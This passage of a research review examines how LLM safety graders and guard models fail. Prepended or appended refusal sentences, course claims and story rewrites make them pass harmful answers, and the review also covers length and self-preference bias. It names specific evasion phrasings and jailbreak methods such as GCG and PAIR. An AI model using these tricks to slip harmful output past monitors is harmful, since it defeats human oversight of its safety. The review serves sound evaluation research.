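GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 have clear but different weaknesses. With the refusal in front, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 verdicts from unsafe to safe and 2 from safe to unsafe. The course claim changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts to safe and 1 to unsafe, but had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. The wrappers had little measurable effect on the remaining graders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model that reasons before it answers, did not exceed its noise floor with any of the nine wrappers. DeepSeek-Chat's rates were also below its noise floor, but only because it was the noisiest grader, so they are weak evidence that it is robust.

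Grading the same text again does not remove these errors. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent, and the course claim flipped 11.9% of its verdicts in all three repeats. Adding the refusal also made GPT-4o-mini's three verdicts on the same text disagree more often, for 10% of the wrapped answers compared with 0.5% of the originals.

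Some wrappers made graders stricter. Adding a disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch 10 harmful answers it had previously missed, without missing any it had previously caught. A fake passage of reasoning had the same result. A closing moral led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 more harmful answers, again with no losses. The study does not explain why, but the closing moral calls the information above it dangerous, which may alert a grader to harm it would otherwise miss. A developer who added such text to every answer could get a worse safety score.

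The phrase list produced the most extreme result. It had correctly labelled 287 refusals, but when the researchers put a sentence promising the requested information in front of each one, it marked all 287 as unsafe. This is puzzling because the refusals still contained their original wording, and the researchers describe the list as marking any answer with a refusal phrase as safe. They also report a flip rate of zero when a refusal precedes harmful content, although such a list should often mark those answers as safe. A list that checked only the opening words would explain the flipped refusals but not the zero. It is hard to draw a general conclusion about phrase lists from these figures without knowing the exact matching rule.

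The two vulnerable graders' errors depended on the type of content. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 46% of disinformation answers, 44% of sexual content and none of the 17 answers about malware. Llama Guard 4, with the course claim, changed its verdict on 35% of privacy answers and none of the 15 about malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

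GPT-4o-mini's errors also depended on which model had written the answer. Adding the refusal flipped 39% of its verdicts on Vicuna-13B's answers and 8% on GPT-4's, so the same sentence would raise Vicuna-13B's safety score much more than GPT-4's. The order of the four models changed in some rankings after the wrappers were added, but the researchers do not claim that the wrappers caused this. Nearly all of these answers came from successful attacks or were plain refusals, the models' scores were close together, and the rankings were unstable before any wrapper was added.

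The general-purpose judges in this experiment were small or mid-sized models rather than their makers' strongest, and the answers came from models two generations old. A length limit cut off about 60% of the answers mid-sentence. The limit affected the original and wrapped versions equally, so it should not have caused the flips, but complete answers might be easier to recognise as harmful.

### Whether a refusal is more than style

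Adding "I can't help with that" before a set of instructions changes what the whole message asserts, and so does claiming that the instructions are for a course. A critic could therefore argue that the two largest effects in the table come from graders responding to content, as they should.

Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and reported separate figures for wrappers that only change the tone (the disclaimer, ethical reflection, fake reasoning, closing moral and lecture). Together, these flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, while wrappers that add a claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%. For every other language-model grader, the tone-only rate was 0.6% or less.

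Most of the effect therefore comes from added claims, as the critic says. The remaining effect is small, although it is four to five times the noise floor of the two affected graders, and its statistical support is weaker. The reflection on ethics had the largest effect of any tone-only wrapper, with a flip rate of 4.8% for GPT-4o-mini. It changed 14 verdicts to safe and 5 to unsafe, which is not a significant difference under McNemar's test after the correction. The effect was significant in a separate comparison with repeated grading, because none of those 14 answers had received inconsistent verdicts without the wrapper.

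If the grader's job is to measure harm, however, the objection does not excuse the larger errors, because the harmful instructions remain just as usable. Under GPT-4o-mini's rubric, an opening refusal does not make harmful content safe, so its 58 flips were mistakes. A differently worded rubric prevented most of them. Llama Guard 4 was given no such rule, but its task was still to label the harmful content, and the course claim removed none of it.

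Human checks support this reading. Annotators examined 100 flips and confirmed 90 as grader errors, including every flip in the sample that had let a harmful answer through. In the other 10, the benchmark had labelled the answer a refusal, but a human found usable harmful content in it. The check was modest, since one annotator was an author of the study and the other labelled only 40 items.

Zhou and colleagues' most effective wrapper combined an apology, a refusal and a hypothetical framing, so they could not tell which part made it effective. An experiment on guard models, published the same summer, tested the apology and the refusal separately.

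### The refusal shortcut in guard models

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, inserted short refusals into harmful answers and gave the edited answers to nine guard models from six families. They used three refusal sentences, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and placed them at the start, middle or end of an answer. As a control, they inserted three sentences that contain no refusal, including one stating that the capital of France is Paris. If a guard model reacted equally to both kinds of sentence, the cause would be the insertion itself, not the refusal.

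The figures below are for WildGuardTest, a benchmark with 282 harmful answers. They give the share of all 282 for which at least one of the three sentences, placed at the start of the answer, changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
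| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages include answers that the guard had already missed, so they are not flip rates as Zhou and colleagues define them. WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the harmful answers, and a single sentence, an apology followed by a refusal, accounted for the full 37.7%. That sentence flipped about 56% of WildGuard's correct verdicts (37.7/67.4). The same calculation gives about 9% for Llama Guard 3 8B, close to the 8.3% that Zhou and colleagues found for Llama Guard 4 with a different set of answers and a longer wrapper.

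Feng and colleagues separated the effect of the apology from that of the refusal by building up the sentences word by word. "I apologize" alone changed WildGuard's verdict on 7.1% of the harmful answers. "I apologize, but I cannot" changed 16.0%, and the complete sentence, "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", changed 37.7%. "Fulfill your request" had no effect by itself. WildGuard responds mainly to a stated refusal, and an apology strengthens the effect. The apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment also contained a refusal, which may have caused some of the effect they measured.

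Feng and colleagues trace the weakness to the guards' training data. Developers often collect safe examples from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful examples from models without it, which tend to comply. Hardly any examples contain both a refusal and harmful content. In WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, used to train the GuardReasoner models, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

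Bayes' rule gives an estimate of the effect of such data, as in the earlier example where an apology multiplied the odds of safety by 9. In GR-Train, 87% of the harmless answers to harmful requests are refusals, compared with about 0.6% of the harmful answers, so a refusal would multiply the odds by about 158. In WildGuardMix, the multiplier has no finite limit because none of the harmful answers are refusals. A guard that learned these frequencies would gain little from checking what follows the refusal.

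The two Nemotron guards fit this explanation. Their training data come from Aegis2, a dataset whose developers added 5,200 safe answers that explain a danger, offer an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere, as well as some that refuse directly. These guards reacted barely more to refusals than to the control sentences. But they also differ from the others in their underlying models and training methods, so the comparison cannot prove that the data caused their weaker reaction. Training one model on both kinds of data would be a stronger test. Size also seems to matter, since the smaller guard in each family was usually more vulnerable.

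A guard could also pass these answers because it misclassifies them as real refusals. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guards give a separate verdict on whether the model refused. When an inserted refusal sentence changed the harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed in 62% of cases for WildGuard but only 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. In the remaining cases, the sentence led the guard to classify the content as harmless but did not change its verdict on whether the model had refused.

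The position of the sentence mattered less than it does when a model is writing an answer. Sentences at the end also changed the guards' verdicts, sometimes more than sentences at the start did. On a second benchmark, Aegis2 Test, refusals at the end changed WildGuard's verdict on 59% of the harmful answers and Llama Guard 3 1B's on 39%.

To locate the effect inside the guards, the researchers trained a set of on/off switches for each guard's attention heads and neurons. They looked for a small group of components that reproduced the mistaken verdicts while the rest of the network gave the guard's normal ones. For refusals at the start of an answer, switching that group off reduced the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also reduced failures for refusals in the middle and at the end, although the search had used only sentences at the start, so the same components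 seem to be involved wherever the refusal appears. The guards still recognised real refusals nearly as well as before.

Part of this improvement may come from greater strictness, because a guard that flags more answers in general is also less likely to change a verdict of "harmful" when an answer is edited. With the components switched off, Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of the unedited harmful answers instead of 64%. But judging from its published scores, the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful fell from about 70% to 56%. This concern is weaker for WildGuard, whose overall accuracy improved slightly.

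### The same answer retold as a story

Edits can also change the style of a whole answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and matched them in 99% to 100% of cases. Four graders labelled both the original and the rewritten answers.

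The story version caused the most errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful answers instead of 12%, ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, missed 70% instead of 50%, and WildGuard missed 12% instead of 2%. All three also wrongly flagged fewer of the safe answers, which suggests that a literary style made them more likely to label an answer safe, whatever its content. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer harmful answer but wrongly flagged three more safe ones. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four graders.

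With only 50 harmful answers, each answer is worth two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The 24-point increase for the HarmBench classifier is 12 answers. Rewriting an answer as a story can also change its content more than adding sentences can. The annotators gave only yes-or-no labels, so a set of instructions could become vaguer and harder to follow as a story but still be harmful enough for a "yes". Some of the graders' leniency might therefore reflect a real reduction in harm. This seems unlikely to explain all of it, because Llama Guard 3 still flagged 49 of the 50 harmful stories.

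Text designed to deceive a grader can cause far more errors than a change of style. In the same study, such text led WildGuard to classify every harmful answer as safe.

Because graders have different weaknesses, averaging their results over many styles can hide serious weaknesses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven safety judges on answers to Chinese prompts that disguise a request, for example as a translation, a role-play or a text-editing task. All seven missed most of the harmful answers written as acrostics, in which the first letters or characters of the lines spell out a message. Most did better when the model had answered in the role of an unrestricted assistant, a familiar form of attack. Their other failures varied by judge.

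## Length and self-preference: separating bias from real quality

Researchers can add an apology to an answer and be fairly sure that the rest of it is as harmful as before. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because the extra text may include a step or a warning that a grader should consider. Self-preference is hard to isolate for a similar reason. If GPT-4 prefers an answer it wrote, it may be biased, or the answer may be better. Estimates of either bias therefore depend on how a study accounts for real differences in quality, and different methods have given very different results for the same models.

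### Lengthening an answer without adding to it

Early studies of LLM judges, which mostly looked at general helpfulness rather than safety, often found that the judges preferred longer answers. Researchers can separate this preference from real differences in quality by looking only at pairs that people consider equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) applied this test to models that judge recorded speech. On pairs that human raters had called ties, every judge preferred the longer answer. The bias left the ranking of the systems largely unchanged, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the extra length did not favour any particular system.

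Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the content fixed instead, using the language model Command R to make each answer longer without changing its meaning. They argue that the longer answers in earlier tests could also contain more information, so judges may have been right to prefer them. With the reworded answers, every safety judge's win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Seven of the 11 judges shifted by 1 or 2 points, always against the longer version, and the other four showed no shift. In the tie test, where a judge compares an answer with its longer rewording, scores ranged from −25 for GPT-4 Turbo to +8 for Llama 3 70B and Command R. Seven judges again preferred the shorter original, though not exactly the same seven.

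The researchers acknowledge that Command R's score of +8 may reflect a preference for its own wording rather than for length, because Command R was also one of the judges. The rewording could also change more than length. In their published example, a tweet that calls the evidence for chemtrails "clear" becomes one that calls it "irrefutable". A safety judge that scored the longer version lower may have been reacting to the stronger false claim.

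Two studies tested newer judges on general quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was not meant to be any better. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of general questions with expert human preferences, and measured the correlation between each judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. Five judges appear in both studies.

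| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured the longer answers in Soumik's pairs, but length had almost nothing to do with its verdicts on MT-Bench. This is probably partly because length, like apologies, matters more when the two answers are otherwise equal. Norman and colleagues also did not control for quality. If the shorter answers in MT-Bench happened to be better, a judge that favoured both quality and length could show no correlation between length and its verdicts.

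Soumik's figures also call for caution. With 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which may be chance. People might also have preferred some of the longer versions. Soumik did compare judges with people on formatting, using 30 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Two annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97%. A similar comparison for the longer answers would show how much of the judges' preference people share.

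Soumik also cut 25 answers short and had the five judges compare them with the complete versions. Each judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 respond to content, because they did not favour longer answers when the extra text added nothing. It is weaker evidence for Llama 3.3 70B, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score.

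### Adjusting win rates for length

Benchmark developers usually cannot rewrite every answer to the same length, so some correct for length statistically. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this version is harder to manipulate with long answers, and its rankings are closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers.

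The method fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices and then removes the part that depends on length. In a simplified form,

log-odds of winning = a + b × (difference in length).

Here a is the judge's preference for the tested model at equal length, and b is the effect of each extra word. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. If its answers are 200 words longer than the reference answers and b is 0.002, length accounts for 0.40 of that 0.41. The adjusted win rate is then almost exactly 50%.

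The regression cannot determine why the judge preferred longer answers. The adjustment removes a bias if they won by repeating themselves, but it removes a real advantage if they won by including steps that the shorter answers left out. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reviews work that splits the win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. That work concludes that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

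AdapAlpaca, proposed in the same work, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids having to estimate how the judge would have rated a shorter answer. But needlessly long answers are then compared with equally long ones, so their wordiness may not lower the model's score.

Adjusting a safety score this way could do more damage. A refusal may be one sentence long, while working instructions for the same harmful request can take several paragraphs. If one model refuses and another complies, the shorter answers really are safer. A regression could attribute the judge's verdicts to length, and the adjusted scores would then make the two models look closer in safety than they are. Comparing refusals only with refusals, and harmful answers only with harmful answers, would reduce this problem, but someone would first have to sort the answers correctly.

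### Length gains in preference training

A judge's preference for length does more harm when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2023 study in which Shen and colleagues found that ordinary reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't make them more helpful. Singhal and colleagues reported the same year that much of the reward gain in preference training came from longer answers.

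A developer can estimate the contribution of length by comparing answers of similar length before and after training. Suppose half of a model's answers are short, with an average reward of 2, and half are long, with an average reward of 4, for an overall average of 3. After training, 90% of the answers are long and the averages within each group have risen to 2.5 and 4.5, so the overall average is 4.3. Of the total gain of 1.3 points, 0.8 comes from writing long answers more often and 0.5 from higher rewards at the same length. Some of the longer answers may be better, so the 0.8 points may include real improvement, but the developer would need other evidence to show it.

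Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but it does not avoid the problem. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites an analysis showing that standard DPO confuses the length of an explanation with its quality. DPO treats the following quantity as an answer's reward:

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model).

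The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms through which training can raise this reward. The analysis proposes correcting for length during training as a partial remedy. *RLearner-LLM* instead changes the reward by adding a model that checks whether an explanation's statements logically support one another.

These results concern helpfulness. A safety reward could push models towards shorter answers, because a brief refusal can be an easy way to get a high score.

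### When a grader prefers its own answers

To measure self-preference, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena. They had eight models judge pairs of answers that included one of their own, then compared how often each judge agreed with people when people had preferred the judge's answer and when they had preferred the other answer.

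GPT-4 had the largest self-preference score. It agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 cases (42.5%) when they preferred the other answer. The score is the difference between those rates, 52 percentage points. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also favoured their own answers, but most of the other models scored close to zero, and three slightly underrated their own answers.

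Errors in human votes can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose that GPT-4 wrote the better answer in 95 of 100 pairs and that people identify the better answer 90% of the time. On average, they would prefer the other model's answer in 14 pairs, and they would be wrong in 9.5 of them. A perfect judge would agree with people in only 32% of those 14 pairs, compared with 99% of the pairs in which they preferred GPT-4. The difference would give the judge a self-preference score of 67 points even though it has no bias. In the actual data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, close to the 86% in this example, so human error could explain a good part of the measured gap.

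Other studies use an independent judge as the standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts the score from a set of trusted "gold" judgments from the score a judge gives its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that also accounts for some judges giving higher scores than others to all answers, and finds that judges favour their own answers and those of related models. If the trusted judgments come from language models, however, they may share some of the judge's biases. A shared preference for Markdown, for example, would not show up as self-preference.

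### Right answers and matched mistakes

Mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions provide a firmer standard because researchers can check the answers directly. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (code). They focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

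Most self-preference in the strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models tended to make this error more often than weaker ones.

Both percentages can be true because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 such pairs. If the judge prefers all 960 correct answers and 34 of its 40 wrong ones, its self-preference is justified in 960 of 994 cases, or 96.6%. Yet it still prefers its own answer in 85% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

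A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right, whoever wrote it, so a vote for its own wrong answer is not necessarily favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that one. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

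The table gives some of their results. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and XSum is a collection of news articles that models summarized.

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 38.4% | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 37.6% | +9.1 |
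| Gemma 2 9B | TruthfulQA | 28.9% | +12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded the control. About half of the experiments lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, especially in the Qwen models and on tasks such as translation and truthfulness. A judge's original score did not reliably predict how much would remain. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answers about as often on MMLU as on TruthfulQA, but the excess over the control was 0.3 points on MMLU and 9.1 on TruthfulQA.

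The control also has weaknesses. Two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad, and a judge has good reason to vote less often for a replacement that is worse than its own answer. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer, or only models of similar ability. The largest models also made few mistakes, and the MMLU result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 50.

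The studies disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning substantially reduced harmful self-preference on MATH500 and MMLU, and that models trained to produce long reasoning had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning. Both results may hold if reasoning helps a judge find errors in general, which would lower the original measure without necessarily affecting the judge's preference for its own text.

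### Recognition, predictability and shared training

A judge usually doesn't know who wrote an answer, but Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, propose that models recognise their own writing, which could explain any remaining preference for it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles and asked each model, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and their self-preference increased roughly in line with their ability to recognise their own summaries.

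Panickssery and colleagues looked for other explanations of this relationship. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or readability of summaries, and found that the resulting models followed the same trend. They also told judges which model had written each summary and then swapped the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled with their own name, but the labels had no clear effect on the other set of articles or on Llama 2. Llama 2 was also a very unreliable judge, reversing its preference 89% of the time when the order of the summaries changed.

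The researchers acknowledge that the correlation cannot prove that recognition causes self-preference. In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer favoured their own summaries once the control was in place. This casts more doubt on the evidence that those two models favoured themselves before fine-tuning than on the changes that fine-tuning produced. Whatever causes self-preference, the experiment with swapped labels implies that a judge should not see the names of the models it is comparing.

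Wataoka and colleagues suggest that recognition may be unnecessary. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, and judges may prefer predictable text in general. They measure this with perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token),

which is low when a model would have been likely to write the same words. Four of the six open models they examined favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the effect was about equally strong when neither answer was their own. In further tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted to perplexity more than people did. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the judge with the strongest measured self-preference remains untested.

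Predictability doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that check answers against written criteria. It measured self-preference with a ratio that equals 1 when a judge treats its own and other models' answers alike. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a health benchmark. Self-preference was also higher when the judge correctly identified an answer as its own, which supports the recognition hypothesis. On both benchmarks, self-preference grew with answer length, perhaps because longer answers are harder to check. Ignoring length can therefore distort estimates of self-preference too.

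Models with shared training could similarly favour each other's answers. Developers often train several models on overlapping data, or train a small model on a larger one's answers, so one model's phrasing may be familiar to another. *Beyond the Surface* identifies answer style and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training as influences on self-preference. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that training small models on larger models' answers could strengthen a shared habit such as favouring apologies, but they did not test this.

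*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes an experiment to separate these possibilities. Its judges never grade their own answers, so any preference must be for related models. The experiment also records how likely the judge would have been to write each answer. If the preference for related models shrinks once the analysis controls for this likelihood, familiar wording explains at least part of the preference.

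### When a model grades its successor or itself

Most of these experiments graded general quality or factual correctness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant say self-preference may have influenced their safety results, because some pairs included an answer from the judge's own model family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's when GPT-4o was judging. They did not measure its effect. Roytburg and colleagues' TruthfulQA results are closer to an honesty test, but a majority vote of three other language models decided which answer was better, and some of those decisions may be wrong.

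Those results give a rough idea of what could happen when a developer uses its current model to compare that model's successor with a competitor. Suppose the successor gives the worse answer to 40% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, the three judges' average excess preference for their own worse answers was about 11 points. If the current model treated its successor's answers like its own, the successor's win rate would rise by about 4.4 points (40% of 11), which could decide a close comparison. The effect may be smaller in practice because the successor writes differently, or larger if the current model produced much of the successor's training data.

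The errors that Roytburg and colleagues subtract when measuring self-preference still count towards a rate such as missed harm. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse TruthfulQA answers a 38.4% chance of winning, compared with about 26.7% for other models' worse answers. The 26.7% is a high error rate for an honesty grader, even though it isn't self-preference. It also suggests that replacing a grader with an unrelated model will help only if the new grader can detect the mistakes the old one missed.

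Failures to detect danger are a particular problem when a model grades its own safety. If the model fails to detect the danger in a request disguised as a chemistry exercise, it may answer the request and then label its answer safe for the same reason. It could grade most answers accurately and still miss the harmful ones it produces itself.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems for reviewing contracts and code in which the agents, the judges and the model that rewrote their prompts all came from one model family. The report lists 11 ways evaluation failed. Because no judge came from another family, it cannot show how many of those failures came from blind spots the models shared.

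When a policy supplies its own reward under GRPO, a uniform preference for its own text cancels out, because every answer in a group gets the same bonus. A preference for predictable text would not cancel, because some answers are more predictable than others. Training would then reinforce the answers the policy was already most likely to give, whether or not they were safe. A KL penalty would do little to stop this, since it discourages answers that the starting model would be unlikely to write.

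A developer could adapt Roytburg and colleagues' control to check for this. Human annotators would collect harmful answers to the same requests from the policy and from unrelated models, matched for severity, and the grader would label them all. If it missed a larger share of the policy's answers than of the others, it would be favouring the policy. If it missed many answers from every source, making it impartial would not be enough, and the developer would need a more accurate grader.

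## Comparing graders with human labels

Researchers usually measure a grader's accuracy by having people label a set of answers and counting how often the grader agrees. High agreement means the grader made few mistakes on those answers, under the labellers' definition of harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that agreement and resistance to artifacts are separate properties. Agreement can also drop on answers that a model gives after a new kind of training or attack.

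Graders that agree equally often with human labels can still make very different errors, which two rates describe better. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. *Who Judges the Judges?* makes it possible to compare seven guard models on both rates, using about 35,000 answers to disguised Chinese requests.

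| Guard | Agreement with labels | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.6% | 45.4% | 93.2% |
| MD-Judge | 83.1% | 46.8% | 92.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 82.7% | 63.5% | 87.6% |
| WildGuard | 82.1% | 23.1% | 96.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.1% | 43.1% | 91.9% |
| NeMo Guard | 80.7% | 25.7% | 94.4% |
| PolyGuard | 33.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% |

Six of the guards agree with the labels about equally often, but WildGuard catches 23% of the unsafe answers and YuFeng-XGuard catches 64%. Only a fifth of the answers are unsafe, so a program that called everything safe would reach 80% agreement.

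Agreement also depends on how many answers are harmful. The guards disagreed with the labels more often on disguised requests than on plain ones in 45 of 49 combinations of guard and harm category. But the share of unsafe answers was also higher for disguised requests, at 20% compared with 1.8% for plain ones. A guard with WildGuard's error rates in the table would disagree with 4.5% of the labels at the lower share and 18% at the higher one, without becoming any worse at recognising harm.

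### How accuracy changes with the attack, the model and the request

Researchers often validate a grader on one collection of answers and then use it to measure new attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether this works. The researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests unaltered and also used four attacks:

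- GCG, which adds a tuned string of characters to the request
- GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's score to tune that string
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered versions and keeps the answer that a judge considers most harmful

People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful. By that standard 1,437 answers, or 22%, were harmful. (One sentence in the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.)

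The researchers compared four graders (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) with these human labels. They used a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders were right 57% of the time on average, though a figure caption gives 53%.

How well JailJudge's scores separated harmful answers from harmless ones varied with the attack. The researchers measured this on answers from Llama 3.1 8B using AUROC, the probability that a random harmful answer gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). JailJudge reached 0.64 for GCG but only 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE. Moving the cutoff between "safe" and "unsafe" cannot fix this, because the scores barely separate the two groups.

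Grading accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. When the requests were unaltered, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Overall, answers from smaller models were slightly harder to grade.

The third source of variation was the request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the graders handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because choosing requests by measured accuracy also selects those on which the graders happened to guess well.

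The researchers had people label only answers that another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This avoided paying people to read thousands of plain refusals, but it also removed most of the easy cases, so the figures above don't mean that graders are wrong almost half the time in ordinary use. If a grader correctly labels all 900 plain refusals in a test set but only 57 of the 100 difficult answers, its overall accuracy is 95.7%. A grader can therefore do very well in validation and still be close to guessing on the answers that determine whether an attack worked. The study also cannot estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because people didn't label the answers it left unflagged.

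Using several graders did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. One grader was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that the other three had all misjudged. On some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

A judge can also agree with human labels without following the definition of harm in its instructions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including three guard models. In most tests, the judges graded users' requests rather than models' answers, though the researchers report consistent results for both.

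They first removed the definition from the instructions. Average accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, so the original agreement was little evidence that the judges had used the definition. The judges had probably learned a similar one during training.

The researchers then changed the definition of unsafe content. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive topic, such as a question about where to find resources on self-harm, as unsafe. On a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%.

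To test whether the judges had misunderstood the rules, the researchers kept the rules but removed any mention of safety and asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could apply the rules fairly well as a sorting task, so much of the difficulty seems to come from what they had learned to call unsafe.

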